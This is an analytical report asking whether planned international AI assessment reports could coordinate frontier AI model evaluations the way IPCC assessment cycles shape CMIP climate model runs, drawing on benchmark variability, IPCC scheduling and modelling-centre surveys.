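# Using shared evaluations of frontier AI models in international scientific assessment reports

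## Climate model comparisons, scientific assessments and AI evaluations

In an assessment report, appointed experts judge the existing evidence on a subject for policymakers, normally without doing new research. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). AI now has two broadly similar efforts: the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which the UN General Assembly created through resolution 79/325.

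Experts who do no research of their own depend on what others have chosen to measure. In climate science, modelling centres around the world run common experiments in rounds under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and IPCC authors draw on the results. *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Carlson and Eyring, 2016) describes a sequence of CMIP phases and a parallel sequence of IPCC reports that rely on them. Companies, governments and researchers all test the leading AI models, but mostly by their own rules and on their own timetables. Whether a planned report on AI could align those tests depends on assessment demand, which is the effect of a planned report on what researchers choose to measure, in what form and by what date.

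### Climate models and CMIP

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the Earth's atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, describes how one works in its primer *Climate Models*. The program divides the planet into a three-dimensional grid of cells. In each cell it solves equations for the movement of matter and energy, passes the results to the neighbouring cells, and solves the equations again for the next time step. Scientists supply the forcings, which are outside influences on the climate such as greenhouse gas levels, the strength of the sun and volcanic eruptions. To check a model, they often start it from the conditions of 1850, feed in the forcings of the years since, and compare the simulated climate with the observed one.

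The grid cells in climate models used to measure around 200 km by 200 km, and scientists can now work with cells of 25 km by 25 km, according to *What is a climate model?* from the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science (NCAS). Most individual clouds are smaller than even these newer cells, so modelling teams have to approximate them. CMIP notes in its overview that each model simplifies the climate in its own way. Given the same rise in carbon dioxide, two respectable models will usually project different amounts of warming.

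If one modelling team assumes high emissions and another assumes low ones, their projections will differ, and nobody can tell from the projections alone how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the assumptions. If both teams run the same experiment with the same inputs, the remaining difference comes from the models. Researchers can then see which results hold across models and which depend on the model used. However, agreement between models does not prove that they are right. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of, or outside, the range that the previous generation of models produced.

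The first coordinated comparison of physics-based climate models dates from 1989, according to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026). (AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, compares weather and climate models that use AI. It does not test frontier AI models.) The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) followed in 1995, under the World Climate Research Programme. Scientists wanted to know why models disagreed even when they had identical inputs. In CMIP's first two phases, 18 models each ran two simulations. One was a control run under constant pre-industrial conditions. In the other, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for 80 years, to about 2.2 times its starting concentration. The difference between the two runs is the model's response to the extra carbon dioxide.

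CMIP has grown since then. More than 50 modelling centres took part in the sixth phase, producing over 14 petabytes (14 million gigabytes) of output. For the seventh phase, CMIP7, Dunne and colleagues set out a compulsory core of experiments, the "entry card" for taking part. It includes the control run, the 1% run, a run in which carbon dioxide abruptly quadruples, and a simulation of the historical period up to 2021. Centres choose what to run beyond the core. One option is the Assessment Fast Track, a small set of experiments that CMIP's organisers picked for early delivery to the IPCC's seventh assessment and other assessments.

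CMIP collects the output of all these runs. Centres put it into a common format and publish it through the Earth System Grid Federation, an open archive maintained by a partnership of modelling centres, so a researcher with no supercomputer can compare dozens of models. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the modellers carry most of the burden while the people who analyse the output in later papers get the credit. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, find that the principle of comparing models under similar conditions has stayed the same since the mid-1990s, while the project's design and motivations have changed significantly.

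### How the IPCC writes and approves a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC says it currently has 195 member governments and conducts no research. Scientists volunteer as authors and assess what other scientists have published. Its three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of limiting climate change. CMIP is not part of this structure. If an IPCC author wants a model run that nobody has done, the IPCC cannot provide it.

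Under IPCC procedures, last amended in 2013 (IPCC, 2013), governments control both the start of a report and its final approval. Experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline. Government representatives, sitting as the Panel, then decide whether to produce the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's bureau selects from these nominees and other experts whose work it knows.

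Scientists write the report from that point. They work mainly from peer-reviewed literature, and may use unpublished material only if they can justify it and reviewers can access it. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft together for at least eight weeks. The scientists use a defined vocabulary to state how certain they are of each finding, which the IPCC (2021) describes in its factsheet on how it works.

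Governments return to approve the summary for policymakers, the short document that condenses each working group's report. They approve it line by line in a plenary session, where authors check that any changes in wording stay consistent with the underlying chapters. The factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) describes this as a dialogue between the people who will use the report and the people who write it. Governments accept the full chapters as a comprehensive and balanced account without going through them line by line, and the cover of the full report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". A minister whose delegation approved a sentence in the summary will probably find it awkward to dispute that sentence later.

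Governments set a report's schedule at the outset, which gives people who produce evidence a deadline. Evidence must be available by the report's cut-off date to be considered, so even a good result cannot be used if it appears later.

### Evaluations of frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its makers can prevent it from doing. An evaluator might test whether a model can solve hard chemistry problems, how often it misleads users, or whether a persistent user can persuade it to help with a weapon after it has refused. A fixed set of test questions is often called a benchmark.

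Developers test their own models and publish scores when they release them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, runs standard tests on many models and checks developers' scores against its own. Academics also run evaluations and comment on how others do so. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives NIST, the US standards agency, researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST was drafting guidance on automated tests and had invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated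 Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

GPQA-Diamond is among the simplest evaluations of frontier AI models. It consists of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, each with four lettered answers, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. Even so, the tester must decide whether to tell the model to reason step by step, how many times to run the whole test, and what "temperature" to use, which is the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The tester must also decide whether an answer counts if the model writes "it must be C" instead of ending with a line in the required format.

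The protocol is the set of written rules that fixes the tasks, the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, the prompts, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring. The harness is the software used to run the model on the test. For GPQA-Diamond, the harness is simple. It inserts each question into the prompt, sends the prompt to the model, extracts the answer letter from the reply and records it.

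Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public software packages that run this test. No two have the same combination of prompt and settings, and the default temperatures are 0, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI also ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. That six-point gap may not reflect a real difference, because it amounts to only about twelve of the test's 198 questions. For a single run scoring near 77%, the standard error is roughly √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or three points, and Epoch AI saw swings of a similar size when it kept the implementation the same.

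The harness matters far more when the model has to act and not just answer. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems in which the model must fix faults in real software. The harness, which many testers call a scaffold, supplies the tools to read and edit files and run code, and manages the model's memory of what it has tried. Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

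Two published scores for the same model on the same test can differ without anyone making a mistake. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI got a mean of 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. A gap that wide seems to be unusual. In a comparison of models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found most developers' scores on GPQA close to its own.

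Climate modelling centres run their own models, whereas outside testers of a frontier model usually send questions over the internet to computers owned by the developer or a hosting company. The testers therefore depend on that company's permission and equipment. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty replies or cut answers short, and these faults alone can lower a model's score.

### The argument from the climate precedent

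Proposals about AI have already used the IPCC as a model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming consensus. Its lessons from the IPCC are about consensus: how the IPCC chooses authors, reviews drafts and words disagreement. The argument from the climate precedent is about producing evidence. People who know that an assessment is coming produce evidence that its authors can use. If the same holds for AI, the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel could bring about coordinated, comparable evaluations that would otherwise not happen, or not in time. This argument needs five premises.

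1. A planned assessment shapes which model runs climate centres do, and when they do them.
2. Centres take part in the common experiments partly for that reason.
3. An AI assessment has, or could have, the standing and regularity to create such demand.
4. Testers can make AI evaluations comparable and citable enough for experts to assess. (Results are comparable when one can attribute the differences between them to the models, because the protocols match or because the effect of their differences is known.)
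5. Those who control access to the models, the money and the staff would respond.

The claim about timing could be true even if the claim about participation is false. Centres might do the same runs for their own research without the IPCC, and only move the dates to suit its calendar. An AI assessment modelled on that example might then be able to reschedule evaluations that someone already wanted to run, but would have no precedent for getting new ones started. Because of the word "partly", however, the participation claim requires only that some centres would do less, or do it differently, if no report were coming. The words "could have" in the third premise also allow for an AI assessment that lacks the necessary standing today but gains it through a change in its mandate or timetable.

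## How the IPCC's schedule shapes each round of climate model runs

The evidence for the first premise is good on timing but weaker on content. CMIP's organisers and the modelling centres plan around the IPCC's deadlines, which sometimes puts them under considerable strain. But the organisers choose the experiments before governments have settled what the next report will cover, so they have to guess, largely from past reports, what its authors will want. The IPCC does not commission the model runs, and people outside it make most of the decisions that lead to a run being used in a report.

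### From a model run to an IPCC finding

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at the new level. The IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C in its 2021 report on the physical science, the first part of its sixth assessment. The standard method for calculating a climate model's sensitivity uses a single CMIP experiment.

That experiment, part of CMIP's compulsory core, is the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial concentration. Modellers keep everything else at its pre-industrial setting and let the model respond for 150 simulated years or more. CMIP's governing panel designs the core experiments and requests them directly, according to *Guest post* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an article that several of CMIP's organisers wrote for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

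The common input here is a single number, but a simulation of the past needs far more. In its running notices to modelling groups, CMIP (2026) lists twelve historical datasets for the current phase, including emissions, land use, volcanic eruptions, ozone and the strength of the sun. Specialist teams compile them, and CMIP's panel decides which versions to recommend. Dunne and colleagues point out that neither these teams nor the modelling centres have structural funding for the work, so CMIP depends on national grants with differing priorities.

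Each centre decides for itself whether to run an experiment, which version of its model to use, how many times to run it, and what output to save. CMIP publishes a "data request", a list of the variables that researchers want from each experiment. Dunne and colleagues describe how 106 authors from 25 countries helped to draw up the current list, starting from 132 variables of general use. By July 2025 it had grown to 1,991. Centres convert their output to the common format, and software checks the files. The archive's operators may remove data that fail. Before publishing anything, a centre must also submit a standard description of its model, which volunteer reviewers check.

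To calculate a model's climate sensitivity from the archived output, a researcher takes two quantities from each year of the quadrupling run. One is the warming so far, ΔT. The other is the energy imbalance, N, which is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. The two are related roughly by

N = F − λΔT

where F is the initial push from the extra carbon dioxide and λ is the additional energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. The researcher plots N against ΔT, fits a straight line and extends it to the point where N is zero and warming stops. There, ΔT equals F/λ. A quadrupling is two doublings, and each doubling has about the same effect, so half of that figure is the climate sensitivity. With made-up but plausible values of 7 watts per square metre for F and 1 watt per square metre per degree for λ, the line reaches zero at 7°C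 and the sensitivity is 3.5°C.

*Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of calculation for 27 models from CMIP's sixth phase, with values from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Journal editors and peer reviewers judged the paper fit to publish, and IPCC authors decided how much weight to give it alongside the other evidence. Governments then approved the wording of the summary for policymakers, which gives the best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

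The IPCC controls only the last two decisions. Any influence it has over the earlier steps must come from other people knowing that a report is coming.

### The sixth assessment's schedule, worked backwards

The table starts from the publication of the 2021 report and goes back to the design of the experiments.

| Date | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2021 | The IPCC publishes the physical science report | Governments, after approving the summary |
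| 31 January 2021 | Last day for journals to accept papers that the report can cite | The IPCC's physical science working group |
| 31 December 2019 | Last day for researchers to submit those papers to journals | The same working group |
| From 2018 | Centres publish CMIP6 output in the archive | Each modelling centre |
| May 2016 | CMIP's panel publishes the final experiment design | CMIP's panel, after consulting centres and researchers |

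Getting from the design to the report took more than five years. The most important date for researchers analysing the output was the end of 2019, the deadline for submitting papers. If a centre published its runs in mid-2019, other researchers had about six months to download and analyse the data and submit a paper. Zelinka and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2020, so they must have submitted it with output from the earliest models. The intervals in the table are also longer than the IPCC had intended, because the pandemic led it to delay both the cut-off for accepted papers, originally September 2020, and publication, originally April 2021.

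Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Hindustan Times in *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* that later assessments can consider papers that miss the cut-off. Full assessments come every five to seven years, so a climate scientist on a three-year contract may well have left the field before the next one.

Earlier rounds lined up with IPCC assessments too. CMIP3 supplied model runs for the fourth assessment, whose physical science report came out in 2007. CMIP5 did the same for the fifth, in 2013, and CMIP6 for the sixth. The numbers have matched since CMIP skipped from three to five. On their own, these pairings are weak evidence that the IPCC's schedule shapes CMIP's. The IPCC may have fitted its reports around CMIP, or both may have settled into cycles of about the same length.

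The behaviour of the modelling centres is better evidence. CMIP6 endorsed 22 specialist comparison projects in addition to the core, each with its own experiments and data needs, and put them all on one timeline. Many of the experiments served research questions with no particular deadline. Dunne and colleagues report that centres were nevertheless eager to finish all of these simulations in time for the sixth assessment, which made an already heavy load worse. They write that the rush ended up "conflating research, assessment, and service timelines". It is hard to explain why the centres hurried unless they were working to the report's deadline.

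Some of the common input data arrived later than planned, and many centres were still producing their simulations of the future when the deadline for submitting papers passed. IPCC authors used the results that were ready alongside results from CMIP5. The delay affected regional information most. Regional climate models add local detail to the output of a global model, so their operators cannot start until the global runs are finished. The coordinated regional simulations in the 2021 report's atlas therefore still used CMIP5 models, which were by then about a decade old. Authors could combine the two generations fairly easily because both used the same kinds of experiment and similar data formats.

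### The Assessment Fast Track

In its seventh phase, CMIP responded to these problems by grouping the experiments that an assessment is most likely to need into an Assessment Fast Track. Specialist projects, of which Dingley and colleagues count 40, can now work to their own timetables. Only the compulsory core and the Fast Track are aimed at the IPCC's seventh assessment, and centres can choose which Fast Track experiments to run.

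According to CMIP's Fast Track page, a task team proposed a first set of experiments in September 2023, after talking to the specialist projects and likely users. Two rounds of consultation with modelling centres and the wider community followed. In March 2024 the team took its final recommendation to the Working Group on Coupled Modelling, the body above CMIP's panel, and the Working Group endorsed it.

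CMIP's organisers chose the experiments for the current round almost a year before the IPCC's chapter list was available. Experts drafted the IPCC outline at a scoping meeting in December 2024. Governments agreed it at a session in Hangzhou that ended on 1 March 2025, according to an IPCC press release. The order was the same in the previous round, when governments agreed the outline in September 2017, sixteen months after the CMIP6 design came out.

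This seems to matter less than it might, because IPCC reports on the physical science resemble one another. Dunne and colleagues say that CMIP gave priority to one group of experiments "given their broad use in prior assessment reports". These experiments simulate the past with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols, or only natural influences changing, so that researchers can work out how much each contributed to observed warming. The guess about the chapters was also safe, because the outline that Vautard and Zhang (2025) presented as co-chairs of the physical science working group in *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* has three chapters on projections, covering global temperature, the wider Earth system, and regional climate and extremes.

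The Fast Track has four kinds of experiment. Prediction and projection experiments include simulations of the coming decade and of the rest of the century under different emissions scenarios. Attribution experiments are the single-cause simulations of the past. The third kind is used to study why models differ, for example in how their clouds respond to warming or how much heat their aerosols keep out. The fourth kind is used to study physical processes. In one sequence, carbon dioxide emissions run at a constant rate and then drop to zero, which shows whether warming continues after emissions stop.

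Research interests also shaped this list. CMIP wanted the experiments to help answer four scientific questions of its own, on patterns of ocean warming, dangerous weather, the carbon and water cycles, and tipping points. Policymakers have reason to care about all four, so the list does not divide neatly into experiments for the IPCC and experiments for science. Most of the experiments would probably have a place in some CMIP project even without a seventh assessment. The IPCC's main influence on content is over which experiments CMIP asks for early.

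The IPCC's schedule most clearly affects the order in which modelling centres run the emissions scenarios. CMIP7 has seven, ranging from a rollback of climate policy to very rapid emissions cuts. CMIP asked centres to run the highest and "very low" scenarios first. These two scenarios give a wide spread of outcomes and let other groups start work. Those groups use CMIP output to study regional climate, ice sheets, and effects on areas such as crops and water supply, and their results are used in other parts of the assessment. They told CMIP that they needed the scenario data by July 2026 to contribute in time.

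CMIP's notices to modelling groups show how hard that date was to meet. In May 2025 CMIP reported errors in the volcanic dataset. The teams producing the ozone data had used that dataset, so they had to restart their simulations. The full set of historical inputs was ready by the end of October. In February 2026, after some centres had begun their runs, CMIP announced that the ozone data did not join up properly with the pre-industrial control. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone in the historical period, and CMIP's co-chairs recommended that affected centres repeat their core simulations if they could.

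CMIP delivered the last inputs for the two priority scenarios in April 2026, about three months later than planned. The new version of the archive opened for CMIP7 data in early June, after CMIP missed an announced date in May. Around 14 centres had said in a survey that they aimed to deliver by 1 July. In April the group that coordinates studies of climate impacts wrote to the centres that it had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the seventh assessment, and asked for any finished simulations of the past so it could start preparing.

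In May 2026, Dingley and colleagues expected the first datasets that summer and recommended that centres publish more broadly by the end of the year, in time for IPCC authors. CMIP calls this a working timeline and says on its Fast Track page that there can be "no definitive timeline" until the IPCC approves the one for Working Group I, which writes the physical science report.

As of early December 2026, the IPCC had not approved the timeline for its Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). CMIP had told centres in January 2025 that it expected confirmation at the end of February. Governments failed to agree then, and the October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row without a decision, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The session resumed online in December and produced a budget for 2027, but governments put off the timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to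 Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Governments disagree mostly about when the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions should come out. Some want both, along with the physical science report, in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that governments will complete in 2028. Others want the two reports to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained after the Addis Ababa meeting. Three put the physical science report in May 2028 and the fourth puts it in April, while the dates for the impacts report range from July 2028 to April 2029. Modelling centres can therefore plan for spring 2028 with some confidence, but groups studying impacts do not know whether they will have an extra nine months.

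Even the firmer publication date of May 2028 leaves little time. The sixth assessment originally allowed about 16 months between the deadline for submitting papers and the report's publication, and the pandemic extended this to 19. The same intervals would put the next submission deadline between October 2026 and January 2027. If modelling centres follow CMIP's advice and publish their output by the end of 2026, other researchers would have almost no time to write papers using it. CMIP's organisers regard the end of 2026 as soon enough, so they presumably expect the IPCC to allow a shorter interval this time. They also acknowledge "the difficulties of working with a moving deadline".

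Deadlines also affect whose research gets into the report. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time, partly because they say scientists from countries with fewer resources struggle to publish before the cut-off. Their critics suspect some of them of wanting to keep the reports out of the 2028 talks. Whatever their motives, the complaint has some substance. A tight schedule favours institutions that already have staff and computing time to spare, so more of the evidence that reaches the report's authors will come from those institutions.

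### The models that ran too hot

A large set of comparable results can still be wrong, and the IPCC faced this problem in its sixth assessment. Of the 27 models that Zelinka and colleagues examined, ten had a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, the top of the likely range in the IPCC's previous assessment. If these models were right, the world would warm considerably faster than policymakers had been planning for. If they were wrong, an average across all the models would exaggerate future warming.

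The IPCC's 2021 report estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming observed since the 19th century, the climates of the distant past, and the relationships between different models' sensitivities and things that scientists can observe today. It did not treat the models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence. The resulting range, 2.5°C to 4°C, was narrower than the previous one, and several of the new models fell well outside it.

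The report then had to project warming for the rest of the century. It kept the hot models in the set but adjusted the results. One method compares each model's simulated warming over recent decades with the observed warming. Models that warm too quickly over recent decades tend to warm more in the future too, so a statistician can use the relationship across all the models to estimate which future best fits the observed past. The report combined estimates of this kind with results from an emulator, a much simpler model tuned to match the report's own assessment of climate sensitivity. Its summary for policymakers notes that this was the first IPCC report to construct its temperature projections by combining model results with such constraints, and that the CMIP6 models had a higher average sensitivity than the assessed best estimate.

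None of this would have been practical without common experiments, because the authors could not have told a hot model from a high emissions scenario. Every model had done the same quadrupling run, so researchers could rank them by sensitivity and see which ones were unusual. The simulations of the past also used common inputs, so the authors could fairly compare all the models with the same observed warming. And because each centre had run the past and the future with the same model, the authors could learn something about one simulation from an error in the other.

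The common output also helped to explain the problem, whereas unrelated projections would at best have revealed it. Zelinka and colleagues could compare how clouds behaved in each model, and they traced most of the increase in sensitivity since CMIP5 to low clouds outside the tropics. As the planet warmed, these clouds shrank or reflected less sunlight, and this effect was stronger in the new models than in the old ones. Modelling centres could then examine how they represent those clouds.

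The correction was made only in the assessment. The archive still holds the hot models' output, so a researcher who averages all the models in it will get the exaggerated warming. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues warned in *Climate simulations*, a 2022 comment in *Nature*, that many studies were doing this. For CMIP7, the organisers have built a tool that automatically compares each model's output with observations, but they ask users not to read its results as a list of good and bad models. They also recommended extending the quadrupling run to 300 years, which should give a more reliable figure for each model's sensitivity.

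## How much the IPCC explains participation by modelling centres

According to Dunne and colleagues, CMIP's projections have played a central role in every IPCC report since CMIP began. Every CMIP phase so far has had an IPCC report to supply, so nobody can observe what modelling centres would do if the IPCC stopped writing reports. The evidence for the second premise, that centres take part partly because of a planned assessment, is therefore indirect. It consists of what centres told CMIP, which experiments they chose, and what other reasons they had. This evidence supports only a modest form of the premise.

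### What the centres told CMIP

CMIP consulted modelling centres twice while it was designing the Assessment Fast Track. The first consultation, in December 2023, went only to the centres. Twenty-five replied, and all planned to contribute to CMIP7, according to the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024). In February 2024 CMIP sent the centres a revised proposal and asked for a single reply from each. Twenty-eight replied. CMIP also opened a separate survey to everyone else, and 21 individuals and 21 organisations replied.

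The first survey asked centres whether they were interested in running the Fast Track simulations "targeted at IPCC needs". They could answer yes to everything, yes to some of it, or no. Every centre that answered yes, in full or in part, also said it would prioritise the Fast Track experiments.

At least 14 of the 25 centres did not plan to run the whole set of experiments, because only 11 planned to run the proposed geoengineering experiment. The survey asked for reasons and allowed more than one. Nine centres said there were too many experiments, and nine said they lacked computing power or storage. Four found the process for publishing data unclear. Only one objected to CMIP's choice of experiments. Nine gave other reasons, for example that an experiment did not suit their model, or that they were a national agency with a set remit.

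Lack of capacity seems to have mattered more than lack of interest. Eight centres said that fewer than 3,000 simulated years would be realistic for the Fast Track, and nine said between 3,000 and 5,000. CMIP's *Consultation* (2024), the background document for the second survey, put the revised proposal at 7,478 simulated years for a centre that ran everything.

In the second survey, 27 of the 28 centres said they planned to contribute to the Fast Track by the end of 2026, though one expected to run only the compulsory core and the emissions scenarios by then. According to the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024), eight centres wanted CMIP to shorten the list of experiments. Eighteen did not, and 11 of those asked for continuing guidance instead. Some saw no need for cuts because they could pick the experiments they wanted.

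Neither survey measures the participation rate. Only 25 and 28 centres replied, compared with about 50 that took part in CMIP6, and centres with no interest in the Fast Track had little reason to reply. The respondents were also reporting only their plans, and they were reporting them to the organisation that hoped they would take part. CMIP did not ask them what they would do if the IPCC planned no report.

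The surveys are more useful where centres had no reason to exaggerate, such as on the limits of what they could do. In the first survey, one centre said it planned to use a model from the CMIP6 generation mainly because of the target date in late 2026, and that it might change its plans considerably if the date moved. Another group thought the date came too early for the development of its new model. By the second survey, 18 centres planned to use only a newer model, three only a CMIP6-class model, and six both.

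These comments are probably the best direct evidence for the second premise. CMIP had chosen the late-2026 date to suit the IPCC. At least one centre was going to run a different model because of that date, so it would have taken part differently if no report had been coming. That is enough to justify the word "partly", but it falls well short of showing that the centre would otherwise have stayed away.

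### Which experiments the centres chose

If the IPCC were the main reason for taking part, centres would probably favour the experiments that its reports use most. The first survey allows a rough test of this. The table shows how many centres planned to run each group of experiments and the minimum number of simulated years for each group. CMIP estimated the years shortly after the survey, using a slightly revised list of experiments. Where the number of centres varied within a group, the table gives the range.

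| Experiments | Centres planning to run them, out of 25 | Minimum simulated years |
|---|---|---|
| Future emissions scenarios | 25 | 695 |
| Clouds and other climate feedbacks | 16–19 | 501 |
| Effect of aerosols and other influences on the energy balance | 18 | 456 |
| Carbon cycle | 17–18 | 900 |
| Single-cause simulations of the past | 14–15 | 1,620 |
| Atmospheric chemistry and aerosols | 12–15 | over 1,300 |
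| Land surface only | 14 | 175 |
| Climate of 127,000 years ago | 14 | 100 |
| Geoengineering | 11 | 50 |

The scenarios fit the expectation. Every IPCC report on the physical science needs projections of future warming, and the scenarios were the only experiments that every centre planned to run. One centre said that if it had trouble finishing in time, it would prioritise the compulsory core and the scenarios.

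The single-cause simulations fit this pattern much less well. Only 14 or 15 centres planned to run them, although earlier assessments used them widely. Up to 19 planned to run the experiments on clouds and feedbacks, which researchers use mostly to work out why models differ. The likely reason is the amount of computing required. The single-cause simulations need more simulated years than any other group in the table, whereas some of the cloud experiments use only the atmospheric part of the model, which takes much less computing. Several centres said their capacity for the single-cause runs depended on staff and computing time.

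Computing time does not explain why the experiments at the bottom of the table attracted few centres, however. The geoengineering experiment attracted the fewest, although it needs only 50 simulated years. It simulates the injection of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and one centre that was leaning against running it called it a "moral hazard". The experiment on the climate of 127,000 years ago is also short, but some centres doubted its design.

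CMIP had picked all of these experiments with the IPCC in mind, so the table cannot show how centres treat work with no assessment deadline. The second survey gives some indication, because it asked centres about any later model they were preparing for the specialist comparison projects after the Fast Track. Twenty-two expected to use such a model for some specialist projects, 20 expected to run some Fast Track experiments with it, and 18 expected to run the compulsory core. Most centres therefore planned to do specialist work without the deadline. Most also planned to repeat some Fast Track experiments after the deadline had passed, which would make little sense if the IPCC were their only reason for running them.

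Modelling centres can change their plans for specialist work. *CMIP6 Source IDs*, CMIP's register of models for the sixth phase, lists the projects that each model's developers hoped to join and those they joined. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2 contributed the emissions scenarios and single-cause simulations as planned, but its developers dropped two projects, on the ocean and on sea ice, and added one on aerosols and chemistry. The register also includes an entry from the French institute IPSL that calculates how radiation passes through the atmosphere and has no simulated ocean, land or ice. It took part in one specialist project, on radiative forcing. It could not have produced a projection for the IPCC, so IPSL must have had a research reason for entering it.

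### Participation from one phase to the next

The first two phases of CMIP had 18 models. For the sixth, climatechange.ie's *CMIP6* forecast around 100 models from 49 groups.

This growth is weak evidence for the influence of the IPCC. The IPCC already existed when CMIP began, so its existence alone cannot explain a later rise. Its reports may have become more important to governments and funders over the same period, but computers also became far more powerful and more countries built their own models. The number of models also exaggerates the growth in participating institutions, because a centre can enter more than one version of its model, such as a high-resolution version and a lower-resolution one. The 100 models came from 49 groups, or about two per group.

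The 28 survey replies about CMIP7 do not indicate a fall in participation either. They are not comparable with the 49 groups in CMIP6, because the survey took place about two years before the first Fast Track data were due.

The number of specialist projects is a little more informative. CMIP6 had 22 endorsed projects. CMIP then stopped endorsing projects and let them set their own dates, and the number registered reached 28 by February 2024 and later 40. Researchers evidently still want to propose common experiments when CMIP does not tie them to an assessment. But registration is much easier than endorsement, and only a handful of centres may be willing to run a registered project's experiments.

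An anonymous referee of Dunne and colleagues' paper attributed CMIP's growth over its last two phases both to demand from assessments and climate services for projections and to demand from researchers for experiments that would improve the models and advance the science. That seems right, and it means that the totals don't show how much of the growth was due to the IPCC.

### Other reasons to take part

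At a public meeting in April 2024, CMIP (2024) said that participation depends on "scientific and other interests". Several of these interests would produce much the same pattern of participation as demand from the IPCC would.

Scientific interest is the oldest motive. A centre that runs the common experiments can see where its model differs from the others and look for the fault. This would explain why every centre is willing to run the core, and why many want to run Fast Track experiments again with a later model. The four research questions that CMIP attached to the current phase are weaker evidence of scientific motives. Chris Jones, who reviewed Dunne and colleagues' paper, did not recall CMIP starting from those questions and suspected that its organisers had fitted them to the experiments later. Dunne and colleagues replied that they had developed the questions and experiments in parallel,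 and they stopped calling the questions "guiding".

National climate services are another plausible cause. Many countries publish their own projections, which planners use for flood defences, farming or health. Cath Senior, a former co-chair of the Working Group on Coupled Modelling, argued in the same public review that the paper had overlooked national assessments. Her examples, which she said came from ChatGPT, included the US National Climate Assessment and the UK Climate Projections. Dunne and colleagues accepted the point and changed the name "AR7 Fast Track" to "Assessment Fast Track". National services need scenarios above all, so domestic needs could explain the unanimous support for scenarios as easily as the IPCC's needs could.

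Other users want the data too. In CMIP's open survey, which let people choose more than one intended use for CMIP data, 18 respondents chose research on climate impacts, 12 chose climate services and eight chose policy. Some of the research on impacts will end up in IPCC reports, but a company or local authority planning for hotter summers needs projections whether or not the IPCC is writing a report.

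Funders may also require or encourage participation. One centre warned in the first survey that external projects would have to pay for much of its CMIP7 work, and that it had not yet secured them. Another was trying to raise extra money locally by arguing that CMIP7 would add something new rather than just repeat CMIP6. The second centre's experience suggests that some funders' priorities conflict with those of an assessment. IPCC authors benefit when centres repeat familiar experiments with better models, since they can compare the results with those in the last report, but a research council may prefer to pay for new experiments.

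Reputation is harder to document. DKRZ, the German Climate Computing Centre, introduces Germany's CMIP6 simulations by explaining how such simulations support the next IPCC report. Presenting the work as a national contribution to a well-known report is an obvious way to justify heavy spending on supercomputers, but it does not show that the centres involved would have done less without the report.

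Reputation and funding are not wholly separate from the IPCC. If a ministry pays a modelling centre to run a set of scenarios because the IPCC will cite them, the IPCC is a cause of the centre's participation, acting through the funder. If the ministry is paying for national flood projections, the centre would run the same scenarios without the IPCC. The survey answers and archived output could look identical in both cases. Telling them apart would require grant applications and budget decisions, or a country that changed its funding when the IPCC changed its plans.

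### The cost to other research

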